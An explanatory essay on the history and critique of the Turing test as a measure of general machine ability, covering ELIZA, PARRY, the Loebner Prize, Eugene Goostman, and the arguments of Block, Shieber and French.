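# Why tests of human-like conversation have been a poor measure of general machine ability, and what researchers have proposed instead

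## What Turing proposed and what a good proxy must do

A conversation test is any test that scores a machine by how people judge its side of a conversation. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, called witnesses, and has to work out which of them is a machine. The test has become a popular measure of progress in artificial intelligence, and many people take a pass to mean that a machine has reached something like human intelligence.

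That last step is a claim about general capability, meaning how well a system performs across many different kinds of task, including ones it wasn't built for. General capability is hard to measure directly because the possible tasks are endless. Researchers therefore look for a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and rises and falls with the one they care about. A judge's verdict after a short chat is easy to collect and understand, but that doesn't establish that it tracks general capability. The question has become more pressing since 2025, when OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test.

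### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who questions both and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help. Ideally they communicate by teleprinter, so that their voices give nothing away. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and most readers have understood the game as human against machine, with no pretence about gender.

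Because the conversation is typed, the test also excludes physical abilities. Turing saw no reason to mark a machine down for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The judge can still raise almost any subject that can be discussed in text, and Turing's sample questions cover a sonnet, a sum and a chess endgame. This breadth is probably the best reason to hope that the game might track general capability, since a program that can only play chess could not answer questions on other subjects.

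In this three-party form, the judge compares a human and a machine side by side. In a two-party form, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The 1950 paper mentions this form only in passing, as a relative of the oral examination. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, describes it in more detail. A jury judges many times, sometimes questioning a real man instead of a machine, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Turing saw that jurors who dread the embarrassment of being fooled might call every witness a machine, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. A judge in the three-party form cannot do this, because one of the two witnesses must be the human.

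The 1950 paper also contains Turing's best-remembered forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, or roughly 125 megabytes. The forecast is equivalent to a win rate of at least 30%, where the win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. At a win rate of 50%, the judge would do no better than chance.

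Several later accounts treat those figures as the pass mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, this confuses the test with a prediction about it, since the time limit, the percentage and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records two other scoring rules: the machine must do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, or judges must be wrong as often as they are when a man imitates a woman. A machine with a win rate of 40% passes by the 70% rule but fails by the better-than-chance rule. If the man-and-woman game sets the standard, the machine's result depends on how well some men impersonate women. Turing also did not expect one date to cover every version of the test. In the 1952 broadcast, he gave "at least 100 years" for a test with no questions barred, as Diane Proudfoot recounts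 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

### Passing as sufficient, and the trouble with arithmetic

Turing did not claim that a machine has to pass his test to count as intelligent. He himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is still "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play the game well. Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, concludes that success is arguably sufficient for thinking but is not necessary. Similarly, breathing unaided is enough to show that someone is alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie, and so would fail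 if the judge simply asked whether it was a machine.

Turing's test supports a conclusion only when a machine passes. That is enough for Turing's question of whether a machine could think at all, but it seriously limits the test as a measure, since someone tracking progress mostly wants to compare systems that all fail or all pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the test as graded evidence, in which longer games, more skilled judges and more trials justify more confidence. This deals with lucky passes but helps much less in interpreting failures, because a machine can fail by having too little ability or by showing too much.

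Turing saw the second possibility. In one of his specimen exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Further on, Turing considers the objection that a judge could unmask any machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the judge. Two years later he told BBC listeners that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum).

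Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, bases a reading of the test on this feature. On this reading, the target is average human intelligence, with its typical errors, and exceptional intelligence is as much a deviation as stupidity. For example, hardly anyone spells perfectly, so a witness who never makes a spelling mistake looks odd, as does one who makes mistakes that people don't usually make. Kabbach concluded that chatbots were unlikely to pass because their makers want them to be correct, but allowed that other training could change this. Contrary to the forecast, GPT-4.5 passed, but it did so under instructions to play a human character, which is roughly what the argument would lead one to expect.

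To see how this affects the score, suppose three systems, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each play a hundred three-party games. Judges ask for sums, advice about a quarrel between friends, and a paragraph in Finnish.

| System | Ability | Win rate, answering as well as it can | Win rate, coached to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Muddles the sums and loses the thread of the quarrel | 10% | 25% |
| Birch | About as good as a typical adult | 50% | 50% |
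| Cedar | Right on everything, at once, in any language | 20% | 50% |

The uncoached win rate rises with ability up to the human level and then falls. Cedar is the most able system, followed by Birch and then Ash, but Birch has the highest win rate, followed by Cedar and then Ash. Improving Birch until it matched Cedar would therefore lower its score from 50% to 20%. Someone who knew only that a system had scored 20% could not tell whether it was slightly better than Ash or far better than any human.

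Coaching removes the fall in Cedar's score but leaves a different problem. If Cedar is told to wait half a minute before answering, get the occasional sum wrong and claim not to know Finnish, its score returns to 50% without its having learned anything new. Knowing how people go wrong does seem to be an ability, and a fairly subtle one, but it is one among very many. Even perfect mimicry only flattens the falling part of the curve, so Birch and the coached Cedar get the same score although Cedar can do far more.

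Weak systems can also gain by concealing their limits. Turing's first sample question asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Many people would give that answer, and so would a program that cannot write verse, so the judge cannot tell from it whether the witness is a person or a machine.

### Four requirements

The example suggests that a proxy for general capability should give more capable systems higher scores, both below and above the human level. Cedar's 20% violates this requirement.

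A good proxy should also respond to changes in ability. A test can rank a few systems correctly and still be too coarse to detect a year of progress in any of them. Once-useful tests usually stop detecting progress because they saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A conversation test with good coaching saturates at the human level by design, because a system can do no better than be indistinguishable from a person.

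A system's score should stay the same if it gets a new name, a slangier tone or a few typing errors but its abilities don't change. Some sensitivity to style is tolerable in practice if it is small compared with the differences between systems. In the table it is too large, since coaching moves Cedar's score by 30 points, three times the gap between Cedar and Ash when both answer as well as they can.

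Finally, a proxy has to keep working when developers try to score well on it. Once a test attracts attention, people will look for ways to get a high score without the ability it was meant to measure. This requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a quantity may track capability quite well for years while nobody is trying to raise it.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) addresses this last requirement by arguing that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Gonçalves draws on Turing's 1950 paper, which expected human fallibility to emerge from teaching and learning without special coaching, and on a 1951 lecture, in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it built itself into a form intended in advance. Without such a rule, Gonçalves writes, the tester would be like a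 physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment.

This reading of Turing is only partly convincing. His passage on arithmetic describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes, and he told readers to reconcile his two accounts of error without doing it for them. As a defence of the test, the reading concedes a lot, because a judge cannot tell from a transcript how a machine acquired its manner. Applying the rule therefore requires an inspector who knows how the developers built and trained the machine. A score that is valid only after such an inspection does not meet the requirement on its own.

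### Whether Turing meant a practical test

Turing may never have meant the imitation game to meet this standard. He wrote that he was asking whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", not how well existing computers would do. He read parts of the paper aloud, sometimes with a giggle, to his friend Robin Gandy. Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered it as more propaganda than philosophy, written quickly and cheerfully to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines.

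Gonçalves develops this into a full defence, arguing that Turing's paper is a thought experiment and that its changing set-ups are concessions to particular opponents. Until 1949 Turing was content to use chess as a test. His critics Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language, so he adopted language instead. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence research, saw the proposal as a way to define their problem and never considered running the test.

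There is also evidence that Turing meant the test to be carried out. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves may be right that this meant building a machine that learns, but the 1952 version with a jury, repeated rounds and a threshold looks a lot like a procedure that someone could carry out. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Turing meant the test as an argument first and an experiment eventually, and left the experiment underspecified because the argument did not depend on the details.

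The defence answered criticism made around the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. The Royal Society in London and the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute held a meeting to mark the anniversary on 2 October 2025 (Hawes, 2026, *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test*). Speakers from several disciplines agreed that the test was no longer useful and should be retired, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. Their main complaint concerned the judges. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor of English, counted seven different imitation games in the paper and argued that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always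 meaningless?*, reports a "fairly unanimous judgment" that the test was pretty meaningless from the start.

Hall's charge is not quite fair to Turing. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves cites, Turing observed that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He knew that people could be fooled. Gonçalves suggests that Turing wanted average judges anyway, partly because experts tend to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a machine's success once they understand how it works. But the test is still a poor measure of the machine if its verdict depends that heavily on who is judging.

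The two camps are closer on measurement than their titles suggest. The speakers in London thought that the test measures the wrong thing, and Gonçalves thinks that Turing never offered it as a practical benchmark. Neither position supports reading a win rate as a level of general capability, but people still connect the two. Four San Diego scholars argued in *Nature* that human-level general intelligence has already arrived, and Johnson's University of California article about them introduces their case with the imitation game and the remark that "that future is here". Gonçalves blames the practical version of the test largely on Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1966 described ELIZA, his small scripted program, as a striking form of it.

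## Simple programs taken for people, from ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, and most histories treat it as the first chatbot. It had no knowledge of the world and no model of what words mean, but people still liked talking to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that some insisted on being alone while they typed. Over the next fifty years, programs with only a little more ability were hard for psychiatrists to tell from people, and fooled half the judges at one contest and a third at another.

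### ELIZA

The program's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who repeats patients' statements back to them as questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method in *ELIZA* with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program checks each word against a list of keywords and finds "you". Each keyword has its own templates, and one template for "you" fits any sentence in which "me" appears later. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program drops the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock phrase at the front to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

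The rule copies "hate" without analyzing it, so any other verb, even a made-up one, would produce an equally smooth reply. The original script changes the pronouns before applying the templates, as *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) points out, but the effect is the same. If a sentence contains several keywords, the program tries the highest-ranked one first.

When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would fit anything or returns to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user describes a father who is afraid of everybody and then types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend having made the user come there. The program used this saved line because it found no keyword in "Bullies", but the reply reads like a therapist's insight into a family.

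Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that patients credit to their listener "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". People's readiness to see understanding in a simple program is now known as the ELIZA effect.

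ELIZA's original code turned up in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on an emulated 1960s computer, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). The code is about 2,600 lines long, including its supporting functions.

ELIZA's early success is weaker evidence about the Turing test than people often suppose. Its users were not judges trying to work out whether they were talking to a person or a program, and it worked best when they had been told to treat it like a psychiatrist. Its success does show how little a program needs to do before people start attributing understanding to it. Researchers have since included ELIZA in proper Turing tests, alongside GPT-4.5.

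### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient who worried about gangsters and crooked betting at the racetrack. It checked each line the interviewer typed for signs of hostility or friendliness and adjusted three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. The program then picked a prewritten reply that suited those levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the same topic or started a new one.

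Many of PARRY's replies were only loosely connected to the question. When asked how he liked the hospital, the simulated patient replied that he didn't communicate very much with others, an answer that would be strange from most people but is quite believable from a suspicious patient. Wilks and Catizone, in *Human-Computer Conversation*, write that PARRY's odder misunderstandings "could always be taken as further evidence of mental disturbance". By their account, the program had about 6,000 patterns and no grammar, and many of its thousands of users refused to believe that it was a computer.

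Colby also ran one of the first controlled experiments modelled on the Turing test, which Colby and Hilf (1972) describe in *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients From a Computer Simulation ...?* Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype. The researchers mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right, about what guessing would produce. Computer scientists, who might have been better at spotting a program, did no better, with 32 of 67 (48%) right.

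With only 41 replies, the true figure for psychiatrists could plausibly be between about 36% and 66%. The experiment's design is a bigger problem than its small sample, because nobody questioned a witness to find out whether it was a machine. The eight interviewers did not know that a program was involved, since the researchers wanted to avoid irrelevant questions, and the judges could only read what the interviewers had asked. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing.

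Colby wrote in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) that asking judges which respondent is the machine was not a stringent test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". He divided the task into being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew too little. General ability is mostly a matter of being a person, which the transcripts hardly covered.

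His group learned more by asking raters about particular qualities. On a scale from 0 to 9 for understanding language, real patients scored 7.42, a newer version of PARRY 5.48 and its predecessor 5.25. These ratings distinguished the program from the patients, and even one version from the other. Playing a paranoid character also did not hide every fault. When the program chose its paranoid replies at random, psychiatrists rated its thinking as more disordered (5.94) than that of the normal version (3.78) or real patients (2.99).

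Weizenbaum responded with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that he said behaved exactly like a patient because it never responded, and that needed only a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is unkind and wrong about autism, but its logic is sound, because a machine that does nothing perfectly matches a character who never answers.

### Boston, 1991

PARRY's judges had only transcripts, but the judges at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, could question the witnesses. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event. Shieber (1994), a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, describes the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

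The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an open test, so they narrowed it. Each witness had a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public with no special expertise in computer science. The organisers planned for six programs and four human witnesses, but after almost two hours of trouble with rented equipment, only two of the humans could take part. To meet press deadlines, the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

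Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. On average, the judges ranked the two humans highest. But five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. This was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two judges took a program by Colby for a human, and one took a program simulating a seven-year-old for a real child. In total, the judges mistook programs for humans in eight of sixty verdicts.

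Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a human witness who was talking about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them did so because they thought no human could know so much about him. A machine that was too good at arithmetic could be marked down for a similar reason.

PC Therapist won half of the vote without much skill. When a judge remarked that a poet's whimsy differed from most people's, the program asked how the judge knew that, repeating almost the whole sentence. When Discover (1992) congratulated the program on its victory a few months later, the program repeated the congratulations word for word and added that it was "not a sarcastic fool like some people".

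Shieber's explanation is that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic, and that no reply can break its rules. Nonsense from PC Therapist was therefore acceptable, and if a reply happened to be apt, a judge could take it as a sign of a real person. He called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought that Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. Epstein similarly told Discover that people are tolerant of wise men, poets and the mentally ill. "We'll accept them as human even if what they say is nonsense," he said.

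The scoring may have caused one or two of the mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases, and that three of the five judges in question had ranked PC Therapist above one or both of the real people. Even if both forced errors involved PC Therapist, three of the ten judges still chose it freely.

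### The argument over the rules

The Computer Museum's newsletter (1992) ran the headline *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test*, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, threatened to sue unless the advertisement stopped. In 1985, in a passage that Shieber quotes, Dennett had already objected to tacit restrictions on what judges may ask. He called them a common misapplication of the Turing test that often leads to "drastic overestimation" of what existing computers can do.

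The Boston rules support his claim. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

The referees had decided what counted as a trick by considering whether someone might say the same thing to a stranger on an aeroplane. A judge discussing Washington could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Yet the breadbasket question would probably reveal more, because any competent adult can answer it without preparation and a programmer is unlikely to have written a reply for it. By banning odd questions, the organisers excluded the ones most likely to show that a program understood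 nothing.

Shieber also thought the contest premature. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. Someone wins with springs on his shoes, so everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years the organisers conclude that flight has made no progress, although scientists have been learning about anatomy and the flight of birds. Like those organisers, Epstein had said in Boston that little had changed since ELIZA. On Shieber's account, the contest could not have detected the progress that mattered, which is a serious fault in any proxy.

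Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that philosophers and scientists had discussed Turing's test for decades without trying it, and that people could discover its practical problems only by running it. A guaranteed annual prize would let entrants work towards long-term goals, and weak early winners would encourage others to do better. He had also wanted to see whether one person could get a whole field moving. He added that research on the springs might have had unexpected benefits, such as a more comfortable coach for Mozart, who complained about the ride to Vienna in 1781.

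The first of these arguments is the strongest, since the Boston contest did expose flaws that were easy to miss on paper. Dennett came to a similar view, writing in a foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008) that the contests had produced important and unanticipated observations. The argument about incentives is less convincing. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and PC Therapist won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

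In a letter to Salon (2003), Loebner wrote that any machine that passed a Turing test would probably do well on other measures of intelligence too, and that it would be interesting to find out. He also called the old limits on conversation, which had been abolished by then, a "horrible rule".

Shieber argued that a test easy enough for the machines of the day would tend to reward tricks, whether it tested conversation or something else. He pointed to contests in extracting information from text, sponsored by the American government, where entrants had drifted from analysing language towards spotting keywords and matching templates.

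### Later contests and Eugene Goostman

PC Therapist won for a third time in 1993. Judges that year also mistook two of the five human witnesses for software, and one judge ranked the program above both of them, according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994). The organisers dropped the limits on topics in 1995, and PC Therapist won again. But a program only had to beat the other programs to win, so the 1995 result does not show that PC Therapist could convince judges who were free to ask about anything.

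Entrants also learned to leave judges less time for questions. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, played Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor in New York with strong opinions about the news. Wilks and Catizone, who worked on it, explain that a program that keeps control of the conversation gives the judge fewer chances to raise something it can't handle, but one that ignores the judge completely reveals that it is a program. CONVERSE narrowly beat an Australian entry that played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. Wilks and Catizone credit the prize with pushing developers to build programs that kept working in open conversation, as many academic systems of the time could not. They also thought it had taken nearly thirty years to get back to PARRY's level.

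The contest never produced a clear pass, and nobody won its $100,000 grand prize. The organising committee resigned together, as Loebner mentioned in a 2001 email. De Aenlle (2001) reported in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* that the chatbots failed to fool the judges at London's Science Museum in October 2001. In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges. The contest last used hidden humans in 2018, and in 2019, its final year, members of the public talked to programs they knew were programs.

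The most famous pass came at a different event, which Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society on 7 June 2014, with thirty judges and five programs. A third of the judges took one program, Eugene Goostman, for a human. Warwick declared that it had passed, treating Turing's forecast about the year 2000 as a pass mark of 30%. Two years earlier the same program had fooled 29% of the judges at Bletchley Park, a difference of about one judge in a panel of thirty.

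Goostman's character was a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. One of its developers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age would know some things but not everything. Readers could also forgive his grammatical mistakes because English was not his first language.

Later that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation with the program. He asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Goostman replied that it couldn't choose right now, and asked where Aaronson was from. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, and later gave the same answer for an ant. It said a millipede had just two, though Chernobyl mutants might have as many as five. Aaronson's questions closely resembled the breadbasket question that the Boston rules had excluded.

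This result is awkward for Loebner's prediction, because a program that had officially passed could not compare a shoebox with a mountain. A supporter could fairly reply that fooling a third of the judges for five minutes isn't a real pass. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed testing whether machines could watch a television programme and answer questions about it, one of several ideas that contributed to the search for replacements.

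### Why failure counted as evidence of a person

ELIZA played a therapist, PARRY a patient, PC Therapist a whimsical talker and Goostman a schoolboy, all characters from whom people expect ignorance, evasion or nonsense. Such a character can greatly change a judge's verdict. Suppose an undecided judge asks how many legs an ant has, and the witness makes a joke and changes the subject. If 2% of ordinary adults and 60% of chatbots would reply like that, the witness is thirty times as likely to be a machine as a human. But if the witness claims to be a cheeky 13-year-old writing in a foreign language, and 30% of such boys would dodge the question, the same reply makes a machine only twice as likely as a human.

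The judge's beliefs about computers also matter. A judge who thinks computers are good with facts might expect only 15% of them to dodge, so a dodge would favour a human by two to one. The same assumption worked against Clay, whose command of Shakespeare fitted one judge's idea of a computer better than that judge's idea of a person. The percentages here are invented, but a judge's expectations can change without any change in what the program can do.

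A character can't hide a program forever, because each dodge adds to the evidence that it is a machine. If each dodge favours a machine by two to one, three independent dodges favour it by eight to one, and ten by about a thousand to one. Short conversations, forbidden questions and talkative programs all reduce the number of dodges a judge sees. Judges who know the usual tricks need to see fewer dodges, and in Boston computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people. A good judge with plenty of time would probably have caught every program described here.

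## A lookup table that passes and an intelligence that fails

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that answers anything a judge types without reasoning. Even the most skilled judge would not catch it. Other critics worried about the opposite case, a highly intelligent machine that fails the test because it isn't human.

### Block's machine

Block first strengthened the idea behind the test. A gullible judge may accept a mindless program, and a sharp one may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, so he left the judge out and supposed for the sake of argument that someone could define what makes a reply sensible. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or choose to act stupid. He then set out to refute the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people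 say to it is intelligent.

A typist can produce only so much text in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In his counterexample, Block imagines a very large team listing every such conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

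The machine never says anything out of place, because the team has already checked every conversation it could have. But it only searches a list, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess. In Block's view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so behaviour alone can't show whether a machine is intelligent.

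### The size of the table

Block knew the list would be absurdly long. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block guessed that 10^15 of them make sense and allowed for a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations.

He also described a more economical machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. On his guess, the judge's opening sentence could be any of 10^15, so the machine needs 10^15 replies. At about 100 bits each, they would fill 12.5 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But each opening can lead to any of 10^15 second sentences, and each of those to any of 10^15 third ones. If both sides use 20-word sentences at 200 words a minute, the table grows like this:

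| Sentences from the judge | Length of conversation | Replies to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 10^15 |
| 2 | 24 seconds | 10^30 |
| 4 | 48 seconds | 10^60 |
| 6 | 72 seconds | 10^90 |
| 8 | 96 seconds | 10^120 |

The second row already requires far more storage than exists on Earth. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) cites estimates that the whole universe can hold about 10^90 to 10^120 bits. Even at the highest estimate, the table would exceed that capacity once it covered about a minute and a half of conversation.

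Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation. He added that a real machine would not need to be perfect. Many people in a long test would get bored, misread questions or complain about having to take part, and a machine might match them with only a small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. This suggestion is more speculative than his main argument, but such a machine would be much closer to the programs that fooled judges.

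### What a pass could prove

Shieber, who had refereed the first Loebner contest, accepted that Block's machine is conceivable. He argued that passing the test is still very strong evidence of intelligence, because no such machine could exist in a universe like ours. He treated the test as an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party tests another's claim by asking unpredictable questions. The questioner never becomes certain, but can calculate the chance of being wrong and reduce it by asking more questions.

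Shieber explains the idea with a dartboard. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land in the red area, red probably covers more than half the board, even if nobody has measured it. Similarly, a judge can use a sample of conversations to estimate how a witness would handle all the others. Suppose a witness counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes the test if it replies sensibly in three-quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random. A witness without the capacity then has a probability of passing below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

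This rules out a machine that types at random and gets lucky, but not Block's machine, which does have the capacity. Shieber used a physical argument to rule that one out. A table covering every conversation of *n* bits needs about 2^*n* entries, so doubling its storage extends the conversation by only one bit. He generously assumed that the universe could store 10^200 bits, enough for conversations of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table would cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if he had underestimated the universe's storage by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the table would cover only about 800 words.

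*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time signals need to cross the machine, since a reply stored on the far side of the universe would arrive too late. This reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, and left open whether another argument might show that passing the test isn't enough to show intelligence. His calculation rules out a complete lookup table but leaves many other mechanisms possible, some of them very simple. ELIZA, for example, was compact but not very capable.

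Daniel Dennett defended the test more directly. *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay first published in 1985, argues that the unrestricted test is so demanding that only a real thinker would pass. In a passage that Shieber quotes, Dennett called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it. He also thought that Turing had meant it as "a philosophical conversation-stopper", not as a tool for evaluating particular models of the mind. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarises the essay as concluding that the test is strong enough "if well used", and that weakened versions were everywhere.

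Shieber's defence needs many conversations, on any subject and with questions the machine's makers can't predict, but each can be as short as about a minute. Dennett's depends less on the length of the conversation than on a judge who is free to ask anything and uses that freedom well.

The conversations in Boston and at Goostman's event were easily long enough for Shieber's argument to apply. But neither event came close to the test Dennett had in mind, because the Boston rules restricted the questions, and the judges Goostman fooled either didn't ask questions like Aaronson's or weren't put off by the answers.

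Shieber's formula also assumes that every possible conversation is equally likely, but people tend to start with greetings and questions about where someone lives. A fairly small store of answers could therefore cover much more of a typical conversation than his calculation suggests. Shieber recognized part of this problem, warning that a tester who keeps to subjects a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript that proves nothing about its general capacity. Because he counts a reply as sensible if the judge would accept it from a human, a pass is also weaker evidence when the judge is lenient, and half the judges in Boston accepted PC Therapist's whimsical nonsense.

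### Questions that only a human life can answer

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses.

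French thought that a judge could catch a machine in much the same way, by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. In one version, the judge puts 50 to 100 of these questions to other people from the same culture, then asks both witnesses the same questions the next day. One question asks for a rating, from 0 to 10, of how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and another does the same for "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The witness whose answers are closer to the average from the first group is almost certainly the human.

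Flugblogs and Flugly aren't in a dictionary, but most people would probably agree that Flugblogs is a terrible name for a cereal. French suggests that it brings to mind words like "ugly", "blob" and "bog". Flugly also contains "ugly", but it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" too, which suit a teddy bear but not a glamorous film star. A machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still get these ratings wrong.

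French argued that banning such questions would not help much because ordinary reasoning relies on the same associations. For example, rating dry leaves as hiding places depends on having seen children play in autumn, even though it looks like a simple question about two categories. A test without any such questions would have to exclude analogies and most uses of categories, which are central to intelligence.

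Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer could get the associations from text without living a human life. His program used how often words appeared together in 350 million web pages to estimate how closely they were related. A rejoinder, *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple examples because it couldn't account for context or how concepts are related.

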